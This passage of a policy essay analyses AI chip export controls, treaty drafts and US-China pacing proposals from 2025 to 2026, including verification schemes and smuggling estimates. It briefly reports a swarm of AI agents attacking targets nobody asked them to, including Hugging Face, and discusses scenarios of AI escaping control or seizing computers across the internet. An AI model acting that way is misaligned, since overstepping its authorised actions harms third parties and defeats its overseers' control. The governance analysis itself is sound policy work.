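The main argument is that a halt achieves little if a major developer ignores it. Scher and colleagues estimated that an American pause would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. The MIRI Technical Governance Team adds in a separate post that a partial halt could make matters worse, because careful developers would stop while reckless ones continued. Researchers might also move to countries without restrictions, and companies there could undercut those that had to pay for safety.

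These estimates date from 2025 and depend on who is ahead at the time. The argument does not depend on the exact size of the gap, because if China could reach the frontier by itself, an agreement among American allies would delay a dangerous system without preventing it.

China also matters as a supplier because, as O'Keefe warned, it could sell chips to states that the allies had cut off. It already makes some notable AI chips and is trying to reproduce each step of the supply chain. As a founding member, it would place its own factories under monitoring and refuse the same customers as the other members. The MIRI team thinks that if China, the United States and their close allies all joined, it would be virtually impossible for any other country to make state-of-the-art AI chips. Chips that outsiders already owned would wear out or become obsolete.

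Other states would find it hard to stay out. Most countries with many advanced chips depend on trade with China, the United States or both, so the two together could offer rewards and apply pressure that neither could alone. The team suggests giving members access to the coalition's computing clusters and helping poorer ones with technology and costs. Non-members' AI services would face import bans, much as in Trager and colleagues' scheme. Large economies that joined early would also pay for most of the initial monitoring, making later entry cheaper for small countries.

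Founding membership would also give China a way to qualify for chips, which Belfield's plan did not. China would help write the conditions and could veto changes to them. That would better address suspicion in Beijing that the rules exist to keep China behind.

### What Washington would give up

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would lose its lead in AI under their agreement. Preserving that lead was an explicit purpose of the 2022 controls. They also write that in mid-2025 neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough about superintelligence to accept a halt. They argue that a 10 per cent chance of human extinction should be enough to persuade them, since governments accept strict rules against much smaller dangers in industries such as nuclear power.

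Whether this reply succeeds depends on which danger an American president fears most. If superintelligence would escape anyone's control, an American version is as deadly as a Chinese one and the lead is worth little. But an official who thinks American companies can probably keep control will see the lead as protection against Chinese military power, and would have good reason to refuse even while accepting that AI poses some risk of catastrophe. The draft is therefore unlikely to persuade anyone who does not already share many of its assumptions about the technology.

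The United States would also lose leverage, because China would gain a presumption of approval for the chips that Washington had been withholding. To limit the damage, the draft requires a departing state to give a year's notice, hand over or disable its large clusters and chipmaking machines, and accept that other members may act against it if it later pursues superintelligence. But a state that leaves to build superintelligence has little reason to comply, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Forcing China or the United States to disable its data centres would be far more dangerous, since both have nuclear weapons.

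The authors therefore suggest stronger options that they left out of the draft. Each founder could hold a switch that permanently disables the other's clusters. Chips could require operating licences from several governments, as in the designs by Aarne and Petrie. Or members could put important data centres in third countries, where the hosts could seize them if a member withdrew. Any of these would make leaving less attractive but would also expose each side to a sudden shutdown during an unrelated dispute.

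Verification would also be difficult because the sites that cause the most suspicion would be the hardest to inspect. The draft lets military and intelligence data centres give foreign inspectors less physical access and rely more on automated checks. Neither government would be likely to sign without that concession. But a secret state project would probably be at one of these sites, and Scher and colleagues expect each country to suspect the other of hiding chips. They also recognise that inspections could leak secrets, and that central control of chips and the tracking of researchers could help an authoritarian government, but they argue that an uncontrolled race would concentrate power even more.

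### What carries over from export controls

Scher and colleagues cite COCOM, the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the recent American chip rules as precedents for their trade article. Their "presumption of denial" for outsiders repeats the phrase that the Bureau of Industry and Security used in 2022 for Chinese-owned chip factories. The drafts also depend on the same few chip companies, and governments that already license these companies' exports would have much of the staff and many of the records they needed. Other parts of the system would have to change:

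| | American chip controls since 2022 | MIRI agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Who may buy AI chips | Depends on the buyer's country and intended use | Members, under monitoring |
| Who decides | The US government | The technical body, subject to American and Chinese vetoes |
| Chips already in use | Mostly untouched | Registered and monitored |
| Developers in supplier states | Free to train | Bound by the same limits |
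| Chinese chip factories | Denied advanced equipment | Monitored, with equipment only by unanimous consent |

The greatest change would be inside the United States. Export controls cover goods that cross a border, whereas this agreement would put Chinese inspectors in American data centres and give them a say over American training runs. Congress would need to pass new laws to allow this. The authors suggest that if the US government had to relocate chips, it could use its power to take private property for public use, with compensation.

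Existing chips are another gap in the export-control approach. Because manufacturers keep making more and better chips, a system that tracks only new production would eventually cover most of the world's computing power. Old H100s would still be dangerous, though, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. The drafts therefore need to include, from the start, the census that Aarne and Petrie proposed for flexHEGs.

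Chips with built-in limits would eventually reduce the number of inspectors needed. Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on such features since CNAS described them in January 2024, and expected that versions able to resist a capable state would take another two to five years to develop. They thought refitting existing chips might take only one or two years more if inspectors already knew where the chips were. Until then, inspectors would have to monitor the machines in person.

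Monitoring would also become harder if governments waited. Checking that nobody is training a new model is easier than checking what an existing one is doing. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that running the models that existed then did not obviously help much towards superintelligence, so inspectors could allow it. Once models can do a substantial part of AI research themselves, inspectors would also have to monitor their ordinary use, and it would be harder to safely offer the incentive of keeping AI chips for peaceful purposes.

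### Six stages

The MIRI authors describe one way to reach the agreement, which they call a hypothetical scenario and not a recommendation:

1. The American and Chinese leaders issue a joint declaration on responsible AI. They promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and both countries start tracking chips and developing verification methods.
2. Officials set up secure lines of communication. Each year the two governments confidentially tell each other about their most important AI systems and data centres, and they announce large training runs in advance.
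3. They negotiate binding limits and test ways of checking how chips are used. Other countries make commitments of their own.
4. The full agreement takes effect, including the ban above 10^24 FLOP and the controls on chip production.
5. Members use the pause to work on making superintelligence safe and on problems such as unemployment and the concentration of power.
6. They build superintelligence under joint safeguards, if they have solved those problems.

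The annotations to the related treaty argue against taking smaller steps first, because the danger may not become clearer before it is too late. Scher and colleagues accept gradual steps because arms control has usually developed that way and because the early steps don't require agreement on a halt. Hotlines and advance notice of large training runs, for example, would be useful even to governments that went no further.

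China would get no promise of chips in the first three stages, and the presumption of approval would begin only in stage four. The paper's separate list of immediate measures would keep advanced chipmaking in a small group of countries and adapt export controls as technology advances. China would therefore have to reveal its data centres and help test inspections while the American restrictions were still in force. China might reasonably ask for something sooner, and the United States could offer a limited supply of chips for the data centres that took part in the tests. This would give inspectors real sites to practise on and show whether each side kept its word.

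## 2026: plans for pacing AI, by an allied coalition or a bargain with China

The treaty drafts of 2025 would have stopped frontier training. In 2026 the debate turned to pacing, or deliberately limiting how fast developers improve the most capable AI systems. In July more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies, by the count of the Institute for Progress (IFP), signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for pacing. They were worried about automated AI research, in which AI models do a growing share of the work of building their successors.

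The 2026 plans use chip controls in two ways to address the risk that China will not slow down if American companies do. Some would keep the controls in place, so that China stays behind while the allies take more care. Others would offer to relax the controls, or threaten to tighten them, to get China to slow down as well.

### A coalition of democracies

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, a leading American AI developer, called for a global coalition of democracies to manage the AI supply chain. Members would freely share AI chips and chipmaking machines with one another and cooperate to deny them to adversaries. Amodei wants the United States to expand and tighten its controls on China, wants other democracies to match them, and calls the MATCH and OVERWATCH bills in Congress a good first step.

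Members would also coordinate their safety rules, which Amodei would base on those for aviation. A qualified outside body would test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. A government could block or reverse the release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Developers would have to protect their models' weights and promptly report serious incidents. Compatible rules across member states would be easier for companies to follow and would help regulators learn from one another how to measure the risks.

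Besides getting chips, members of the coalition would defend one another against hostile uses of AI, speed up the spread of its economic benefits, and work together on problems such as mass unemployment. In return, they would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards on their own governments' use of AI. The coalition would begin with democracies, which Amodei expects to join readily, and then admit less aligned countries willing to meet its standards. He hopes the whole world would eventually join.

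This is conditional access, but the conditions are political as well as technical. In Belfield's plan, a Gulf state could import chips once inspectors had approved its regulation of AI developers. To join Amodei's coalition, it would also have to limit how its police and army used AI. Amodei doesn't say who would inspect candidates or how a member could be expelled, and each state would keep full authority over its own affairs. As in *Chips for Peace*, the coalition could do little to correct a powerful member that tested its models carelessly.

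Denying chips also has a purpose apart from safety. Amodei expects AI to become the main source of military and economic power, and compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines. On this view, chips are dangerous in an adversary's hands however carefully it tests its models. China therefore could not qualify just by accepting safety inspections. It would also have to change how its state uses AI, which the Chinese government would probably see as a demand for political reform.

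*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that even if China is not racing towards superintelligence now, it may feel compelled to start once the idea of a race takes hold. A coalition that openly makes staying outside it less attractive could put the same pressure on China.

Amodei has a commercial interest in the controls because Anthropic competes with Chinese developers. IFP points out that while chips are scarce, each one sold to China leaves fewer for American organisations. Self-interest is a weaker explanation for his support of testing, which would impose costs on Anthropic, although a large developer can bear those costs more easily than a small one. His commercial interest is a reason to judge the case for denying chips separately from the case for testing models, but it does not make him wrong about the danger.

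### Can a coalition grow into a global regime?

In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, a commentary published by the Toda Peace Institute, Jordan Ryan (2026) accepts Amodei's account of the danger and his case for binding regulation at home, but objects to the international half of the plan. A pathogen designed with the help of AI, or an AI system that had escaped control, would threaten people whatever their government's alliances. He argues that a coalition that excludes much of the world will struggle with verification and legitimacy. Inspectors need to see the places where the risks are, including places the members do not trust, and states are more likely to obey rules they helped to write.

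He contrasts the coalition with the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the IAEA, which governments designed for rivals as well as friends. He also notes that developing countries appear in Amodei's international plan only as recipients of benefits, although many have weak health systems and poorly defended infrastructure. Ryan proposes four steps:

- The UN General Assembly would start a process on verifying frontier AI before the next big jump in capability.
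- The states most exposed to biological and cyber risks would have a central role in setting standards for testing and reporting.
- Experts would draw on arms control to design checks that work between rivals.
- A body with legitimacy beyond any one coalition would certify the most dangerous systems and could restrict them.

Amodei answers the charge of exclusion by saying that membership can grow. This works better for verification than for legitimacy. Each new member could open its data centres, so the coalition would see more of the world as it expanded, but late entrants would still have to accept standards that others had written. The history of the Non-Proliferation Treaty supports both men to some extent. Even that treaty, which had global ambitions, grew slowly, and China and France did not join until 1992. But it had recognised both as nuclear-weapon states from the start, so they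 knew the terms on which they could join. Amodei's coalition could likewise publish exact entry conditions for each outsider, including China.

A global body would not by itself solve the problem of verification. Ryan recalls that the United States rejected a draft inspection protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention in 2001, after years of negotiation, and concludes that governments should start designing inspections early. The episode also shows that a powerful state can belong to a universal treaty and still refuse to be inspected.

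### Amodei's three steps

By September Amodei had decided that testing finished models was not enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) he gave two reasons. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because models were helping to build the next generation. And a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take control of computers across the internet. He thought that an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities, if developers used it for safety research, could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

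1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, continuing access much like an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Frontier companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult and needs government support.
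3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

The steps need not happen strictly in this order. Anthropic committed to the embedded evaluators without waiting for its competitors, and Amodei asked governments to require them at other companies.

The evaluators would have access to a company's systems, so they might notice if it ignored a warning sign in its latest model. Earlier chip plans lacked this check, because a chip registry shows only how much computing power a company has, and a power meter may show only when it is training. But an arrangement that depends on trust between an American company and an American non-profit would be hard to extend to China, because foreign evaluators with the same access could learn how to build the models.

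Amodei returned to the third step in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), describing it as coordinating with China on AI safety while "holding the line on export controls". He opposes a general pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build the most powerful AI first. The United States would thus be asking China to slow down while continuing to withhold chips and trying to keep its own lead. A Chinese government that shared Amodei's fear of losing control of AI might still agree, since slower AI development in the United States would make China safer too, but one that doubted the danger would see the proposal as a request to accept second place.

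### Trading throttling for pacing

Goldstein and Salib's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (*Lawfare*, 6 October 2026) argues that China will not agree to a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States must be ready to use the threat of throttling China to bring about a mutual deal. Under the exchange described in the subtitle, "Trade Throttling for Pacing", Washington would give up its ability to hold China back, and both countries would slow down. The obvious tools for throttling are the controls on chips, chipmaking machines and rented computing power.

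Their premise about China is plausible because a slowdown lets the leader keep its better models and whatever military advantage they bring, while the follower gives up its chance of overtaking. The follower has little reason to sign unless the deal offers more than its present position, or unless its prospects without a deal get worse, as they would under a threat of throttling.

An example with invented numbers can illustrate how the threat could succeed and how it could go wrong. Suppose that winning an AI race is worth 1 to either country, and losing it or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. A race has a 10 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. If it doesn't, each country is equally likely to win, but throttling cuts China's chance to 30 per cent. A deal avoids the catastrophe and divides the value of 1 between the two countries.

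| Outcome | Worth to China | Worth to the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Race on even terms | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Race with China throttled | 0.27 | 0.63 |
| Deal that preserves an American lead | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Deal between equals | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Without throttling, China would reject a deal that preserves an American lead, because it values racing at 0.45 and the deal at only 0.30. Both countries would accept a deal between equals. With throttling, China would accept even a deal that leaves it behind, but the United States would reject an equal deal because it values racing against a weakened rival at 0.63. It would prefer the equal deal only if it put the chance of catastrophe above about 29 per cent.

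A stronger throttle therefore reduces the United States' need for the fair deal that the threat is meant to produce. Goldstein and Salib's exchange works best if American leaders take the risk of catastrophe very seriously, or if they commit beforehand to the terms they would accept. China would need such a commitment in any case, as it would under Belfield's plan.

A threat also has to be about something that has not happened yet. Amodei wants to expand the controls whatever China does on safety, and would keep them during the talks. If Washington fully followed his advice, it would have little left to threaten and would not offer relief. To bargain, it would have to hold some restrictions in reserve or treat existing ones as negotiable. Many supporters would resist this because they see the controls as protection against Chinese military power.

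### Plan A and the chips left idle

The AI Futures Project, a research group that writes detailed scenarios about AI, described a bargain between the United States and China in *AI 2040: Plan A*. As *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) summarises it, the two countries agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. They pause frontier development in 2035, at about the level of top human experts, and restart it in 2040.

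The group explained several of the plan's mechanisms in *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 post. One mechanism, "inference-only retrofitting", would adapt existing data centres to run finished models but not train new ones, so owners could keep earning money from their chips. If governments needed an agreement before this technology was ready, each might temporarily have to shut down the large majority of its AI chips. The group also wants early action against "dark compute", or unmonitored chips outside the agreement.

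A second mechanism is total research transparency, under which all AI research would be public. This would make violations easier to notice and give developers less reason to seek breakthroughs, since rivals would have immediate access to them. The United States would be unwise to do this alone, because it would give its algorithms to China. Within an agreement, the loss would matter less because China would publish its research too and both countries would limit how they used the research.

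The plan also has to deal with the chips that pile up during a long pause. If the agreement collapsed, each country could use them all for training at once, and AI might advance much faster than if there had been no pause. The AI Futures Project therefore proposed "mutually assured compute destruction", a name modelled on nuclear deterrence. It is meant to keep either side from leaving the agreement with a huge stock of computing power to race with. The proposal carries the same danger as the shutdown switches that Scher and colleagues considered.

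*Agreements Have a Clock* argues that restraint under Plan A and similar agreements holds only while each country would still have time to respond if the other secretly broke the rules. If inspectors need four months to discover a violation and the victim needs three more to restart its own frontier training, the agreement is safe only when the violator would need more than seven months to gain a decisive lead.

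That margin can shrink during the pause. If the stock of AI chips doubled every year from 2035 to 2040, it would grow 32-fold. A forbidden training run that used a fixed share of the stock would then take 10 days instead of 320. Inspections that were fast enough in 2035 could be far too slow by 2040. Governments could limit the danger by capping chip production, as the 2025 treaty drafts proposed, or by keeping most chips in facilities that cannot be used for training.

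### Starting at home

In Plan A, international coordination comes before serious domestic regulation. In its August post the AI Futures Project suggested that the reverse might be better in practice, and offered four tentative rules for American companies:

| Rule | Example |
|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Companies use all their compute to serve outside customers |
| Fixed shares of compute | At least 70 per cent for customers and 25 per cent for published safety research |
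| Only older models for AI research | A model must have finished training at least nine months earlier |
| Ceiling on risk | Outside assessors put each company's existential risk below 1 per cent a month |

The simplest is the pause, which the group regards as a stopgap. Companies would then follow either the fixed shares or the rule about older models, and eventually the ceiling on risk. Auditors with extensive access would check how companies used their chips. Under the second rule, the auditors would not have to decide which experiments counted as safety research. Companies would have to publish the results and most of the code, so a company that secretly worked on making its models more capable would be funding discoveries that its competitors could use.

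The ceiling is far less strict than it may sound. If three companies each ran an independent risk of 1 per cent a month, the chance of at least one disaster would reach 40 per cent in 17 months:

1 − 0.99^(3 × 17) ≈ 0.40

The group itself calls this risk enormously high. It chose the figure as an example of what the United States might achieve alone while staying ahead of China. For development at full speed, it assumed a 75 per cent risk.

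The group gives several reasons for starting before China agrees. It estimated that Chinese developers were four to eight months behind but would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. Much of China's progress comes from training on the outputs of American models and using American algorithms, so slowing the American frontier would slow China too. China might also introduce similar rules on its own. If it did not and was about to take the lead, the United States could speed up again. Meanwhile, American companies could improve their security, which the group considers too weak to stop a determined state from stealing their models.

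*Agreements Have a Clock* raises the opposite possibility, that domestic pacing rules can increase the risk for the world. A country that slows down alone may lose the lead that let it be careful, and two closely matched rivals may then race harder. The AI Futures Project accepts that domestic rules can gain only about a year, whereas an international agreement could gain years or even decades.

Chip controls matter because they help determine how long the American lead over China in AI lasts. In August 2026, IFP put that lead at about eight months and estimated that, in the best case, it could be extended to more than two years through tighter controls on chips and chipmaking machines, better protection of model weights and action against copying. It also recommends a chip registry, which the Bureau of Industry and Security would build from chipmakers' sales records. These measures would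 give the United States more to bargain with, but would also make Beijing more suspicious of American motives.

### Checks that both countries could accept

Under IFP's plan, pacing would depend on evidence. Governments would first set thresholds by specifying which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks. If development crossed a threshold, companies would move people and computing power from that research to serving customers or making AI safer. The plan resembles the "if-then commitments" that Hatz recommended. Governments that disagree about the danger could prepare the same response, though they would still have to agree on the thresholds.

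Two of the report's 23 recommendations concern other countries. Recommendation 22 is that the US government use its AI dialogue with China to draw up joint guidelines for managing the risks of rapid gains in capability. Officials would also discuss which verification technologies they might use, and whether to inspect each other directly or rely on a third party. IFP cites the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, where American and Chinese companies signed safety commitments. Those commitments were voluntary, so they are better evidence that the two sides can agree on a text than that they would accept inspection.

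Recommendation 23 would bring in other countries that have national AI institutes. The existing international network of such institutes would work with countries outside it, including China, to develop common guidelines and verification techniques. One reason is that both American and Chinese developers use large numbers of chips in third countries, which an agreement between the United States and China alone would not cover. Once these countries had agreed on good methods, they would encourage wider groups of states to adopt them.

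Neither recommendation promises China chips in return. IFP argues that as China's own models improve, China will face the same dangers. IFP reports that the compute needed to train a model of a given capability may be falling at least tenfold a year, compared with threefold in the estimate Scher and colleagues used, so many more developers will eventually be able to afford to train one. Shared danger may be enough to start a discussion about guidelines, but perhaps not to open data centres to foreign inspectors.

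The technology for such inspections is still early, so IFP wants the US government to develop it with industry, test it on real hardware and set up a fully verifiable data centre. Ordinary power meters could help distinguish training a model from running a finished one, because training produces large coordinated peaks in electricity use, while running a model tends to draw power more evenly. Nobody yet knows whether this would work against an operator who disguised one as the other. Inspectors could also recompute samples of a developer's work, as in Shavit's scheme. Intelligence agencies would look for undeclared data centres.

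IFP admits that foreign governments may distrust tools developed with US government help, but considers speed more important than involving them early. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives more weight to this distrust. The paper, published by the Safe AI Forum on 24 November, has 12 authors, including both Chinese and Western researchers. It draws lessons from past cooperation and discusses how the two countries could develop verification technology that both would trust. Aarne and Petrie had suggested joint design as a way to do this.

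Shih and colleagues begin by turning the goals of AI governance into concrete claims that someone can check. A promise to develop AI responsibly is too vague, for example, whereas a promise not to exceed a certain amount of training compute can be true or false. They then discuss three complementary approaches, which earlier proposals help to illustrate:

| Approach | A possible form |
|---|---|
| Oversight-based | Evaluators work inside a company and examine its records |
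| Proof-based | A developer uses cryptography to show that a run obeyed a limit, without revealing the model |
| Infrastructure-based | Meters and network monitors show what a data centre is doing |

Combining the three approaches is useful because each has a different weakness, and a cheat would have to get past all three at once. People can be deceived or bribed, cryptographic proofs are still very slow for large models, and a meter provides little information about how dangerous a model is. Shih and colleagues say that the mechanisms vary in maturity and that finding arrangements acceptable to both countries will require more research, testing and contact with officials and industry.

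Some of the tools could come from export enforcement. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) examine checks that the United States could introduce in about a year to establish where a chip is, who is using it and whether the use is forbidden. The Bureau of Industry and Security, exporters or accredited private auditors could carry out the checks, and Avellar and Grunewald think they could also help to monitor a future international agreement. Only the check on use bears directly on pacing. China would be unlikely to accept findings from the American bureau that denies it chips, and would be more likely to accept them from private auditors approved by both governments.

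*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of methods for verifying AI agreements, acknowledges that it does not work out how the United States and China would each check that the other was enforcing the rules at home, or what should happen after one caught the other cheating. Its figure for the size of facility that outsiders can detect, 10,000 H100-equivalents, comes from a single analysis. Amodo, in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, argues more hopefully that good technology would let the two countries pace AI without naive trust. Technology would remove the need for such trust in detecting a violation, but each country would still have to believe that the other would respond to one.

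### China's position and the talks of 2026

Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping agreed at their May 2026 summit in Beijing to start government talks on AI. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, Beijing announced the dialogue as a formal result of the summit, while Washington had issued no parallel statement by the time the article appeared. China evidently wanted the talks seen as an agreement between equals, which fits Goldstein and Salib's view that it will not accept a subordinate place.

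China has also been building its own institution. According to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), the chair's statement from the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July recorded an agreement to establish a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization headquartered there. The statement also supported responsible international cooperation on open-source AI. The organization gives developing countries an alternative to a coalition led by Washington, without first asking them to help deny chips to another country. Support for open-source AI also works against any plan to withhold dangerous models, because chip controls can slow the training of future Chinese models but cannot stop a Chinese company from publishing the weights of one it has already trained.

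CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, urged both governments in a commentary to move quickly on the dialogue. It saw signs of agreement on the importance of AI safety, including among the heads of leading laboratories in both countries. The commentary suggests that at least some Chinese experts think the two countries can work together on safety, though it is not a statement of Chinese policy.

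American experts disagreed about how much to attempt. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) proposed that officials discuss pacing at the September dialogue, define the most urgent dangers and share safety research. Sheehan's *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026) described a more modest approach, "AI safety in parallel". The phrase implies that each country would make progress without waiting for a joint regime. This would fit the AI Futures Project's idea of starting with domestic rules, though neither country could be sure what the other was doing.

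By September, fears of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for Trump and Xi's next meeting, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). In *The Narrow Path to a Xi-Trump AI Deal*, Campbell (2026) considered a sweeping agreement to slow AI unlikely but thought cooperation on the most dangerous risks was possible.

The outcome was closer to the narrow version. Xi visited Washington for a three-day summit, and on 26 September both governments said they would set up a channel for handling AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). They also said they would speed up work on crisis communication between their armed forces. CBS News reported no major breakthroughs, but analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating. *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair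 and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) gives the White House's account.

The two leaders also agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), but they appeared to view the danger differently. *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) contrasts Trump, who has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, with Xi, who said the technology must develop under human control. Xi's statement is compatible with pacing but does not commit China to it, because every plan described here, including those China would reject, could claim to keep AI under human control.

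An incident channel would be useful even without an agreement on chips. If an American model escaped and attacked Chinese computers, US officials could explain that it was an accident before Beijing took it for a deliberate attack. IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes developing such a channel through a coordinating group with specialist subgroups, introduced in phases and including technical officials, industry and cybersecurity experts. The proposal is based on an existing forum in which the two countries' armed forces discuss incidents at sea. After an AI incident, the two sides would consult and review what had happened.

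These reviews could give governments practice in sharing sensitive information and judging whether the other side's account was true. But they would not reveal a secret training run, because each country would choose what to report. To reach a pacing agreement, the two governments would still have to agree on what to limit, accept some form of inspection and decide whether a country that complied could buy chips.

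Washington has not settled the last of these. On 2 December Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) described a choice between a transactional approach to China and robust enforcement of the controls on chips and computing power, and called a middle path more likely. That path could undermine both kinds of plan, because Amodei's coalition depends on effective controls, while Goldstein and Salib's bargain depends on China believing that the United States could tighten the controls and would relax them in return for a slowdown.

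## How much leverage chip controls still gave by late 2026

A threat to withhold AI chips gives leverage only if the buyer wants them badly and cannot easily get them elsewhere. By late 2026 Chinese developers could smuggle chips, rent them abroad, buy Huawei's or make do with fewer. Even so, China remained far behind the United States in computing power. But the proposals need chip controls to do more than preserve an American lead. Some rely on them to stop particular training runs, others to persuade China to accept inspectors.

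### Smuggled chips

The often-cited estimate that about 140,000 chips were smuggled to China in 2024 comes from CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, whose 2023 registry proposal also addressed smuggling. They modelled two routes, small purchases through shell companies and large ones through real cloud companies acting as fronts, and ran the model many times with different values for the unknowns. The estimate is the median of results that ranged from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. At the median, smuggled chips made up about 10 per cent of the training compute China acquired that year, but the share could have been from 1 to 40 per cent.

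Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) extended the estimate to the end of 2025 using two methods. The first added up the smuggling cases alleged in indictments and news reports, then scaled up the total to allow for undetected smuggling. It gave a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents. The second multiplied the likely number of sellers in China by the likely sales of each, and gave a median of 700,000. The table shows the combined results, with CNAS's interval as Epoch AI reports it.

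| Estimate | Period | Median | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 chips | 66,000 to 440,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 chips | 110,000 to 751,000 |
| Epoch AI | Both years | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The two methods support each other less than they seem to. The count of sellers borrows from CNAS's model, and the export-based estimate relies on a guess that outsiders detect about a quarter of all smuggling. Half of the alleged total comes from a single case, in which American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Super Micro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. Customs records are a separate clue. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion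 of exports to China. Innocent discrepancies in trade statistics are common but rarely this large.

Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips provide about a third of China's computing power and 3 per cent of the world's. Smuggling therefore helps China considerably without bringing it close to the United States. It is a bigger problem for a regime that has to find every large cluster. The MIRI agreement is the most vulnerable, because only 1,000 unregistered H100s could exceed its training limit in less than six weeks. Fist and Grunewald's registry could make future smuggling harder, but random checks cannot find chips that left the legal market before the registry began.

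David Feith (2026), a former National Security Council official who supports tighter controls, described another leak, apparently a legal one, in *AI and the American Dream*, his June testimony to the Senate banking committee. The Trump administration stopped enforcing the Diffusion Framework in May 2025 without formally replacing it. This seems to have let foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies buy servers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the GB300, although their parents could not import them. The Bureau of Industry and Security declared on 31 May 2026 that such sales needed a licence, but the Bureau has few resources for catching those who ignore the requirement. CNAS calculated that smugglers probably made about $140 million in profit from three reported cases, while the Bureau spent $55 million a year enforcing export controls.

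### Rented chips

Chinese companies could also use American chips without owning them, by renting computing power from data centres in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security has tried to close this route with a rule in force since 19 November 2026. According to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a seller anywhere in the world now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to Chinese companies or their foreign subsidiaries. The requirement also applies when a data centre takes on such customers after buying the chips.

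"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which regulators calculate by multiplying a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit corresponds to about 760 H100s, which is low enough to affect any serious developer. At 30 per cent of top speed, those chips would take 14 years to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP, but only 51 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, the level at which the MIRI agreement would ban training.

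Data centres that already served such customers have until mid-February 2027 to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies. It formally repeals most of the Diffusion Framework, including the licence requirement for model weights. O'Keefe's plan would have needed such a requirement to keep dangerous models away from non-members.

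A Chinese company might hide behind a foreign shell company, since the rule depends on what the seller knows. It might also split its work among several data centres, each below the limit. The Bureau anticipated such splitting by counting data centres as one if they are networked to share work and data. Splitting should therefore be harder for training than for serving customers, because separate sites can serve customers independently.

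Moonshot, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, shows how much rented chips matter. It was already short of computing power in July, when it stopped accepting new subscriptions for Kimi K3 (Shen, 2026, *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*). In the week the rule came out, it abandoned a $150 million deal to use Blackwell chips in Indonesia, according to The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months. It expects the gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

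The cancelled deal is firmer evidence than the forecast, because nobody has yet observed the predicted delay and Moonshot had not lost all its overseas access. If the forecast is right, the United States can slow a leading Chinese developer considerably but not stop it. Goldstein and Salib want Washington to trade this kind of power for a mutual slowdown, but Washington has now used part of it without asking for one.

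The new rule does the most damage to Egan and Heim's customer checks, because American providers cannot supervise a Chinese company that moves to Chinese data centres. The Bureau could preserve some supervision by licensing data centres whose Chinese customers report large training runs and test their models, but nothing suggests that it plans to.

### H200 sales

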